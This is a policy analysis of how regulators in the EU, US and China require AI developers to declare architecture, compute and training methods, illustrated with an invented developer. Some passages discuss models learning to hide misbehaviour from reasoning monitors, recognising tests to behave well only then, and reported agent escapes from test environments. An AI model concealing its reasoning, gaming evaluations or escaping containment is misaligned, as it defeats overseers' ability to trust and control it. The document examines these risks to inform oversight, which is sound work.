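The European Commission lets developers ignore the compute used by attention when a model has many more parameters than a twelfth of its context length. This looks like an error, because a twelfth of a 128,000-token context is about 10,700, and any modern language model has far more parameters than that. The rule would let a developer ignore attention in Llama 3 405B, though attention would take nearly 40% of the compute at that context length. The test makes sense if it compares the width of the layers, rather than the number of parameters, with a twelfth of the context length. Llama's width of 16,384 is only about one and a half times 10,700, so by that test a developer should include attention.

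A long context does not guarantee that a model uses it well. In Meta's tests, GPT-4 found all the facts hidden in a long text, while Llama 3 405B found 98.1%. But on multiple-choice questions about long English texts, GPT-4 scored 72.1 and Llama scored 83.4. The summary of the register that McKernon and colleagues propose does not list context length, which is strange for a form meant to be easy to fill in.

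### Compute outside the simple count

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, for 2.788 million chip hours. Only 5,000 of those hours went to the stages after pretraining and context extension, in which V3 learned some of its reasoning by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model. Casper and colleagues call the figure misleading because it leaves out the training of R1. DeepSeek did say that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but a reader who saw only the $5.6 million would underestimate what it took to build the model.

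Adding the teacher's cost is not simple either. The version of R1 that DeepSeek released started from V3's pretrained parameters, so adding that version's full cost to V3's would count the same pretraining twice.

The European Commission and Casper and colleagues draw the boundary in different places.

| Use of compute | Does the European Commission include it? | Would Casper and colleagues include it? |
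|---|---|---|
| Writing private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | No | No, if others made it and it was free |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No | Yes |
| Training models that score the main model's answers | No | Yes, as part of development |
| Training alternative versions and discarding them | No, if people only learned lessons from them | Yes |
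| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Yes |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Yes, because it changes the parameters | No, if it adds no capability |

The compute that Northlight, the invented developer, would declare depends most on whether its teacher's training counts. If the teacher, which has 300 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the same student, Northlight would declare 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's guidelines and 4.9 × 10²⁵ under the stricter rule, which includes the teacher's training.

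The Commission's rule is useful because each figure describes one model. But if a developer never releases the teacher, the student's compute figure doesn't show that there was one. A regulator could get most of the missing information by asking whether there was a teacher, how large it was and whether the developer had released it, though rivals would also be interested in the answers.

A count of training tokens also misses much of the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data written by models. In one stage of Llama 3's training, Meta had the model write between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and a second model picked the best, so the count would include only that answer. Writing a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the answers are equally long and a developer keeps one in twenty, it uses 40 operations on writing for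 every six on training.

The Commission counts all twenty answers if the data is private but none if it is public, since nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other public text. A developer could exploit this by publishing its own dataset before using it. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free public resources, but suggest regulators might still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months.

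Reinforcement learning can involve several models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) has separate terms for a reward model, which gives one score to a complete attempt, and a value model, which estimates at every token how well the attempt is going. Both add operations for every token they process, and the developer also has to train the value model during reinforcement learning.

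Northlight used 400,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each. If an attempt averages 20,000 tokens, generating the attempts and training on them takes about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. A reward model and a value model the same size as the main model would double that, which is still under 2% of Northlight's total FLOP, although this stage may be what makes the model good at mathematics or programming.

A regulator could not work out the compute used in this stage by subtraction either. Northlight declared 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and 1.2 × 10²⁵ for pretraining, a difference of 10²⁴. Because it rounded both figures to two digits, the true remainder could be anywhere from almost nothing to 2 × 10²⁴. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report that developers can support with records. If the report listed each stage separately, the regulator could see whether a developer had doubled the compute it used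 for reinforcement learning, even when the total hardly changed.

The same difficulty arises when one company modifies another's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the EU's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The final stages of DeepSeek-V3's training took 0.2% of the total chip hours. A company could repeat that work on someone else's model and stay far below the one-third threshold.

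### Training methods that affect safety

Most of a training recipe has little to do with safety. Meta's report gives the exact learning rate used to train Llama 3 405B, but a regulator could do almost nothing with it. A few methods matter much more because they affect how far anyone can trust test and monitoring results.

One of these is rewarding a model for how its hidden reasoning looks. Users may never see this reasoning, but a developer or an outside evaluator can read it for signs of cheating or deception. If the developer also gives a higher reward during training when a monitor finds nothing wrong in the reasoning, the model can earn that reward by behaving well, or by behaving badly and leaving the evidence out. A monitor that sees only the reasoning cannot tell these apart, so training may encourage either one. Clean reasoning would then be much weaker evidence that the model was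 behaving well.

A regulator that relied on monitoring a model's reasoning would want to know whether any reward in training had depended on the content of that reasoning. The developer could answer yes or no, name the training stage, and give the share of tasks involved. A rival would learn far less from this answer than from the tasks or the grading code.

The question has to be broad enough to cover unintended effects of training. A reward model that scores the reasoning along with the answer may favour tidy reasoning even if nobody intended it to. Distillation could then pass that habit to another model. DeepSeek reports that V3 picked up R1's patterns of checking and reflection, and a student model that copies a teacher's useful habits could copy its concealment too. A developer that had never rewarded its own model's reasoning would therefore still need to find out how the teacher was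 trained.

Regulators also need to know whether a developer trained a model on material resembling the tests used to evaluate it. Meta tried this by adding the practice problems that accompany two mathematics tests near the end of training. Its 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 24.0% on one test and 6.4% on the other, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta says it left the practice problems for common benchmarks out of this stage when training the models it released. Without such a statement, a regulator comparing two small models could mistake gains from practice problems for greater general ability.

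Compute accounting can reveal a developer's safety methods. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, so that a compute threshold does not discourage that work. To claim the exemption, a developer would have to give a justification that an auditor could check, which would mean explaining what the training did. Some explanations could be sensitive, because describing how a model learned to refuse dangerous requests might help someone undo that training.

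### What the registry proposal asks for

McKernon and colleagues would make developers register a model before public release if it meets any one of three illustrative thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² active parameters. They suggest a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models in high-risk fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. DeepSeek-V3 falls well below all three general thresholds.

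Several fields do not concern architecture. They would record who is responsible for the model, how the developer protects it, what it is for, how it performed in tests and how the developer monitors it after release. The register would also record whether the weights are public, because a developer cannot withdraw weights that others have already copied. The hardware field would contain only general information.

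The proposal groups parameters, compute and data together. Research on scaling laws, the statistical relationships between these quantities and performance, suggests that a model improves most when all three grow in the right proportions, so a regulator can interpret each figure better when it has the other two. McKernon and colleagues want both the total parameter count and the average number active across many kinds of input, because a large model that uses few parameters at a time may perform worse than a smaller model that uses all of its parameters. The EU's documentation form also has a field for parameters.

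Developers would state the amount of data and choose its types from a list, such as text, images or genetic sequences. They would not have to name their sources at first, because companies treat these as a competitive advantage and fear copyright lawsuits. The declaration would not cover the quality of the data.

The architecture fields are meant to help a regulator interpret the other numbers and notice changes that could cause a sudden jump in capability. A developer would declare the model's general design, its types of layers, and any external memory or search system attached to it. Asking about external memory and search is sensible because a model that can look things up in a large store of documents depends less on its context length. McKernon and colleagues admit that officials would find it hard to verify these descriptions, and that developers might therefore keep them vague. They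 also reject a simple list of designs to choose from, because new designs appear too often.

The summary of the proposal has no field for training techniques. McKernon and colleagues do ask for the compute used in later training stages, and they recognise that these stages can greatly change a model's behaviour despite using a small share of the compute. But developers would report this compute as part of a single total, where a small stage is easy to miss.

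### When two declarations look the same

The main objection to declaring architecture is that two models with the same design can have very different abilities. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 both have 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). But R1 reached about the level of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and *LLMs4All* attributes this to R1's training, above all to reinforcement learning. A regulator reading only the parameter and architecture fields could not tell V3 and R1 apart.

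The proposed register might not have required a full new entry for R1. Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, a developer could add a new version to an existing family by giving only its name, unless the version exceeded earlier ones by around 20% in size, compute or data, or did markedly better on tests of dangerous capabilities. R1 was no larger than V3. If its extra training added less than around 20% in compute and data, whether it needed a full entry would have depended on the capability tests. McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist.

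If the form also asked which training techniques a developer had used, the answers for both models could be the same, because DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on V3 as well. To see the difference, the regulator would need to know how much reinforcement learning each model had received and on what kinds of task. But those tasks are part of the training recipe that developers most want to protect.

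Llama 3 supports the objection in a different way. Meta says that the architecture barely changed from Llama 2, and attributes most of the improvement to better data and more training. A declaration would show that the training data grew from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion and that the largest model used almost 50 times the compute, but it would not show the improvement in data quality.

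The objection is a good reason not to rely on a description of the design to predict capability. A regulator that wants to know what a model can do will usually learn more by testing it. But it can still use parameter counts to check compute, and that check put DeepSeek-V3 on the correct side of the EU's threshold. The regulator also still has reason to ask about methods that make tests less trustworthy. To catch a change like the one from V3 to R1, it could require a new filing whenever a developer adds a substantial stage of reinforcement learning, however little compute it takes, and then test the model again.

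## What must developers declare today, and what do they publish anyway?

Of the laws now in force, the EU's AI Act most explicitly requires developers to document architecture and training methods, although they usually keep this documentation on file until an authority requests it. American state laws cover safety practices instead. China's registration rules focus on training data and on what a service may show its users.

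### The European form

*Annex XI* requires the technical documentation for a general-purpose model to include the architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and techniques, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the developer designed the model to optimise for, and the compute, time and energy that training took. Developers of models with systemic risk, a category defined partly by the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, must also describe how they tested the model and adjusted its behaviour, and how the pieces of software around it fit together (the "system architecture").

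Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns the first part of this list into the Model Documentation Form. Developers who sign this voluntary EU code from 2025 may use the form or record the same information in another way. The form is meant for the European Commission's AI Office, national authorities, and downstream firms, which build products on someone else's model. The table fills in the form's main technical fields for Northlight, the invented developer.

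| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, about 20 words | Transformer, mixture of experts | Same | Same |
| Design of the model, about 100 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum input size | 256,000 tokens | No | 256,000 tokens |
| Total parameters | 1.2 × 10¹² | More than 1 trillion | More than 1 trillion |
| Training process, about 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
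| Reasons for training choices, about 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of training data | 2.0 × 10¹³ tokens | 2 × 10¹³ tokens | No |
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| Compute to write 100,000 tokens | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | No |

The four written answers about architecture, design and training come to about 720 words. *Annex XI* calls for "a detailed description" of the model's elements, but the form accepts a general one. The form's sample answer on training describes a model that starts from random parameters, learns to predict the next word, and then learns from human preferences, which would fit many language models. But Oliver and Bommasani say that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could insist on more.

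The form has no field for active parameters, which is a strange omission because the number is important for checking compute. The AI Office can still estimate it by dividing training compute by six times the number of training tokens. For Northlight, this gives about 108 billion, slightly more than the true 100 billion because the compute figure includes the stages after pretraining.

The bottom row of the table gives a better answer. At two operations per active parameter for each token, 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for 100,000 tokens implies 100 billion active parameters. Oliver and Bommasani included this field to help estimate energy use, but a national authority can also use it to calculate the active parameter count quite precisely, even if it learns only that Northlight's model has more than a trillion parameters in total. The calculation depends on the developer choosing a simple task to measure.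 If the developer measured one very long text, attention would add to the compute and make the active count look too high.

Other fields are too coarse for the checks a regulator would want to make. The AI Office receives the number of chip days to only one significant figure. A developer that used 149,000 chip days could enter 100,000, and its chips would appear to have run almost 50% faster than they did. National authorities learn the training time only as a range, such as one to three months.

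Downstream firms may be getting less information than the Act requires. Annex XII of the Act entitles them to "the architecture and number of parameters", but the form gives the number only as a range. The top range starts at 1 trillion parameters and has no upper limit, so a firm building on one of the largest models would learn very little about its size.

Developers can leave some of the most useful facts out of their written answers. Northlight distilled its model from a larger one that it never released. The form has a field for models that a developer modified or fine-tuned, but only if they were already on the market. Another field covers models that generated synthetic data, but Northlight's larger model only scored existing text. The AI Office would find out about the larger model only if Northlight mentioned it in its 400 words on training. The form also has no field for the amount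 of reinforcement learning, or for whether any reward depended on the model's hidden reasoning.

The treatment of data is even odder. Developers describe how they cleaned and filtered it in about 300 words, and they give this description to downstream firms as well as to the authorities. Customers may therefore learn more about how a developer prepared its data than about how it designed the model, though in Patel and Han's experiments better data saved more compute than better model recipes did. Most developers will presumably write something general, such as "we removed advertisements and duplicates", which would reveal little.

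Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence that meets the Act's conditions are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk. The Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to satisfy the annex without the protection that signing might give.

### What the Commission can demand

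The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers keep the completed form until the AI Office asks for it. National authorities have to ask through the AI Office. Under the code, each request must include its legal basis and purpose.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission make these requests. It can demand the documentation and any additional information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying with the Act, so it is not limited to the 720 words. An official who read that Northlight had used "a new gating rule" could ask for the rule itself, if the Commission could explain why it needed to know.

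Article 92 applies when documents are not enough, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. An evaluator with access to the source code could read the gating rule and the reinforcement learning recipe even if no form has a field for them. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), from the news site The Next Web, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

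By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's account of a Euronews report. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. This was the first reported use of the Commission's power to ask developers its own questions, though it may have made other requests in private, and it did not concern architecture or training methods. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The documentation form does not cover containment, so a regulator following up an incident may find the form less useful than the power to ask questions.

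### American law

The United States came close to a federal reporting rule in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any they planned to train within six months. The department based the rule on an executive order by President Biden and on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence.

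The proposal covered four subjects: training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights and how they were protected, the results of safety tests, and other information about safety, reliability or national security. Architecture was not on the list, but the fourth subject was broad enough for officials to ask about it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule.

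California, New York and Illinois then built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. A safety framework is a company's written account of how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing these frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation.

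California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. When a developer releases one, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models in-house. A developer could supply all of this without revealing how many parameters its model has or how it trained the model.

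Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. New York has already borrowed from the law for its RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 did make distillation legally important, because it covered some models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A developer would have had to know the teacher model's origin to know whether the law applied. New York later amended the Act to follow California's more closely, and it takes effect in January 2027.

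Illinois requires more checking than the other two states. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that large developers there will need annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors will check whether a company follows its safety framework, and might see some training methods in the process.

### The bill that names architecture

The clearest American proposal to make developers declare their models' architecture is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025 by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market.

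Developers would also have to give the department, on request, the materials it needed for the programme. Under the bill, these may include the underlying code, the training data, the weights, and detailed information about training and architecture. That would cover every row of Northlight's invented declaration, including the reinforcement learning recipe. A developer that refused could face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

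The department may request the items on the list, but developers would not have to file them automatically. Still, one department would have access to the weights and methods of every leading American developer, and a cautious official might request everything to avoid missing something. Solender (2026) reported a year later, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

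### The White House reviews

In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The government has not published the framework its reviewers use, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers ask only for access to a finished model or also ask how the company built it.

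The reviews seem to have become less voluntary since then. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the administration's current approach with a licensing system in which developers need approval before release. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If Northlight described its gating rule to its auditors or the reviewers, there would be no published rule on who else could read the description.

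### Three bills in December 2026

Congress had three main frontier AI bills to consider at the start of December. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to committee on 23 July. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. The revision changed at least one important part of the July version, which would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

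The July text's public reporting list closely resembles California's: release date, languages, types of output, intended use, restrictions, and risk assessments with their results. It leaves out architecture, parameters and training methods. Large developers would also register with the Commerce Department every year, but the registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, with no information about the models. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

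The bill's audits could still expose secrets. Each large developer would have to pay an outside auditor to check each year whether it had followed its own safety framework, and would have to show the auditor all the information reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could forbid the auditor to take notes or copy anything, and could require the audit to take place on its premises. If the training recipe had no bearing on the safety framework, the auditor would have no right to see it.

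Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face a second check. An organisation licensed by the government would assess at least every six months whether their safeguards were good enough, and could demand records and access to staff. The government could request the organisation's unredacted report and supporting material, which might include a description of a training method if the assessors had considered it relevant to risk. The law would exempt this material from public records requests.

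The FRONTIER Act has a weakness in how it deals with algorithmic progress. The official in charge must review the compute threshold at least every two years, taking "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account, but may only raise it. Lowering it to keep up with better methods would need a new act of Congress. The official would also have to judge how far methods had advanced, even though developers would have no duty to report them.

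Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the bill's outline on 19 November, and the sponsors have since circulated a discussion draft. The announcement promises safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from developers, but does not mention architecture or training methods.

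Even so, the draft might reveal more to officials than a form would. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them in-house. An evaluator who works in the building is likely to learn how the company trains its models, even if nobody writes it down. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, could also limit how fast capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". To enforce a limit on inputs, CAISI would need to know what they were. Compute is an obvious input, but if CAISI also counted the work that AI systems do on designing new methods, it would need to see some of that research. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

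Senator Adam Schiff introduced the third bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe no duty to declare architecture or methods in this bill either. But a licence gives the regulator considerable leverage. If an official says a fuller account of the training would speed up an application, the developer has a strong reason to provide one, even if the law does not require it.

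A narrower bill from the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have CAISI track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would have companies report every quarter.

The American proposals mostly let evaluators decide which technical details they need. An advantage over the European form is that an evaluator can follow up a surprising test result with questions about the training that produced it. But a regulator gets no standard set of figures from every company, so it can't easily compare companies or notice that one has found a much more efficient method.

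### China's filings

China has two overlapping procedures, and both apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The first comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Within ten working days of starting a service, a company must file its name, the kind of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, its own assessment of the algorithm's safety, and a summary for publication. The summary explains the algorithm's basic principle, how it operates and what it is for. Later rules extended the procedure to software that generates text, images and other media.

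The second procedure, the registration of generative AI services, grew out of interim measures that took effect in August 2023. A company has to pass a security assessment before offering such a service to the public. A technical document from 2024 sets out what the assessment covers, which is mostly the sources of training data and the model's output. For example, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. Much of the prohibited content is political.

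Neither procedure is based on parameter counts or has a training compute threshold. A small model used in a public chat service may need to be registered, while a much more capable model that a company uses only for its own research may not. Under the interim measures, officials inspecting a company can also require it to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules, and the mechanisms of its algorithms. An official could interpret "mechanisms" to include a gating rule or a reinforcement learning recipe, so Chinese developers can be legally required to disclose more than the routine filing suggests. It is hard to know from outside how often officials make such demands.

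### What developers publish anyway

Some developers publish their models' architecture voluntarily. OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count in 2020, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Other leading developers have mostly done the same for their closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service.

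OpenAI went back to publishing architectural details when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The model card lists the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, as having 20.9 billion total parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, and 24 layers with 32 experts each. OpenAI had little reason to hide these numbers, because anyone who downloads the model can read them from its files.

The card also gives enough information to estimate the training compute. The larger model took 2.1 million chip hours on Nvidia's H100, and the smaller one took almost ten times fewer, so about 210,000 hours. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the chip-hours formula gives:

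$$C \approx (2.1 \times 10^{5} \times 3{,}600) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is close to the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Outsiders could compare the two models only because OpenAI had published figures for both. It has not published such figures for its leading closed models, which are the ones a regulator would most want to compare.

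The best measure of the wider trend is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main model. Bommasani, who helped to write the EU's form, is one of its authors. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers changed some of the questions and the set of companies between editions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

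DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all released model weights, but they scored only 32, 31 and 26 in the 2025 index. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, scored 46 and 35, and IBM came top with 95. A company can make its architecture completely public and still score badly, because the index also covers subjects that are not in a weights file, such as where the data came from and how people use the model.

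Regulators can download an open-weight model and inspect its architecture, so a duty to declare the architecture would tell them almost nothing new. A duty to declare training methods would be a larger change, because the weights do not show which tasks, rewards and teacher models were used to produce them. Outsiders know about the reinforcement learning that separates DeepSeek's R1 from V3 because DeepSeek chose to describe it in a paper, though it did not release the training data.

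## Could capability tests or company-wide reporting replace the declaration?

People who oppose declaring methods propose testing the model instead. A regulator who cares whether a model can break into a power company's network will learn more from watching it try than from reading a page about gating rules. Test results also reflect the effects of secret methods. If Northlight's new gating rule makes its model better at hacking, the model's score will rise even if Northlight never mentions the rule. Tests would also have distinguished DeepSeek's V3 from R1, which the parameter and architecture fields could not do.

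Testing also exposes fewer secrets, because an evaluator can give the model tasks through the developer's own service without learning how the developer trained it. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to base the law itself on capability and have CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, define frontier models by what they can do. But a developer could not then be sure the law covered a model until after training it.

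### What tests miss

Testing a finished model may come too late, because the developer may already be using it in-house and a thief could copy the weights. Evaluators could test unfinished versions instead. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training. These tests would still give only partial warning, because the last stages of training can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's pretrained parameters, and testing the model before that further training would have given little hint of how well R1 would reason.

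A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the evaluator may have written poor prompts, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. Suppose each independent break-in attempt by a model has a 1% chance of success. An evaluator who lets it try ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who lets it try 500 times has a better than 99% chance of getting in. Knowing something about how the model was trained would help the evaluator. If Northlight had trained its model on thousands of tasks that involved a web browser, the evaluator should give the model a browser.

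Anthropic admits that its own tests have limits. Its *Risk Report* (2026), an account of the catastrophic risks its models might pose, warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure improvement.

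Testing also requires access to the model. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A law could make developers hand models to their own national regulator, but other governments might have to wait.

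### Explaining a sudden jump

A new model could score far above the trend because its developer used ten times the usual compute, or it could get the same score because the developer found a better training method. Few rivals can afford to copy a model that took that much compute. But if the developer found a better method, many companies could catch up once it spreads, and the regulator may need to lower its compute threshold.

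Testers may not even agree that capabilities jumped. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes in a 2026 report that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend. But Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to explain a speed-up even with good access. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Over eleven weeks, Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

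METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A regulator with honestly reported compute figures and test scores could attempt the same check without reading anyone's methods. It was harder to choose between the remaining explanations. METR subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, while one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A declaration of architecture would have done little to settle this, because neither hiring nor AI assistance is part of a model's design.

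### What declared methods are good for

A developer can declare its methods before training begins, when there is no model to test. But methods are a poor basis for predicting the model's abilities. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs while progress came from scaling up pretraining, but sees increasing evidence that this period is ending. No one, including Northlight, can calculate a score on a hacking test from Northlight's 400,000 reinforcement learning tasks without running the training.

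A developer might have a forecast of a model's test results, based on smaller trial runs. A regulator could ask for the forecast before training and compare it with the actual results afterwards. A model that did much better than its developer expected would deserve a closer look. The forecast would also reveal far less than a declaration of the model's architecture and algorithmic methods.

| Regulatory task | Capability tests | Declared methods |
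|---|---|---|
| Choosing which training runs to watch | Too late, except on unfinished versions | Early enough, but a weak guide to capability |
| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | The most direct evidence | Help evaluators decide what to try |
| Judging whether test results are trustworthy | Limited help, since a model may recognise the test | Useful on a few points, such as whether any reward depended on hidden reasoning |
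| Explaining a jump in capability | Show its size | Can identify the cause if it lies in the design or training |
| Updating a compute threshold | Useful together with compute figures | Little help without a measured efficiency gain |

Capability tests are better than declared methods for deciding whether to allow a release, which is the decision that matters most. The strongest case for declaring methods is as a supplement to testing, and for that a regulator needs answers to a few specific questions more than a full description of the methods.

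### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This approach suits dangers that involve a whole company. Poor security at Northlight could expose every model it has, including the teacher model it never released. If the law applied to Northlight as a company, nobody would have to decide which of its models were covered.

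A law based on total spending would make some technical fields unnecessary. Whether Northlight has to count its teacher's training matters a great deal under a model-based threshold, but a spending-based law would not have to settle the question, because Northlight paid to train both models. The regulator also would not need the number of active parameters to check whether the law applied. The FRONTIER Act already defines large developers partly by their spending.

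But a regulator could not tell from Northlight's size whether the company's latest model is dangerous or its test results are reliable. The regulator would still need some technical information, although it could question a handful of companies instead of designing a form for everyone.

Spending thresholds, like compute thresholds, go out of date as methods improve. A law limited to big spenders would not cover a small company with an unusually efficient method, and neither would a duty to declare methods that applied only above a compute threshold.

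### Quarterly reports on automated research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) uses both kinds of threshold in its blueprint for federal law. The law would cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The government would test these companies' models and examine their safety practices, with a permanent team similar to the one the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. Each check can catch something the other misses, since a test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer has done nothing about it, while an examination can show that the developer never ran the test.

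Companies would also file confidential reports on how much of their AI research AI systems were doing. ARI singles out this subject because automated research could produce new dangers faster than regulators can revise their standards, and because human oversight shrinks as automation grows. Every quarter, a company would report figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of compute it used for autonomous work and the share of the results that a human examined. If automation changed materially between reports, the company would have to notify the government within four business days of discovering the change.

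The company's own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work AI had replaced, would only supplement the auditable figures. ARI is right to be wary of them. Brinsa describes informal polls at Anthropic in which staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up only about twofold. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, it found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because the sample was too small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence that included its own tests of the model.

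ARI does not ask companies to describe their methods. Suppose Northlight reported that autonomous AI systems had used 40% of its research compute, up from 10% the quarter before, and that the share of their work checked by humans had fallen from 50% to 5%. The government would have good reason to send examiners, but it would not know whether the systems had discovered anything. They might have halved the compute needed for a given capability or spent three months on dead ends.

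The filings could also miss a major advance. If two of Northlight's researchers had thought of the new gating rule themselves, the automation figures would not have changed and Northlight would not have had to send a notice. The filings would have missed the transformer for the same reason, since human researchers invented it in 2017.

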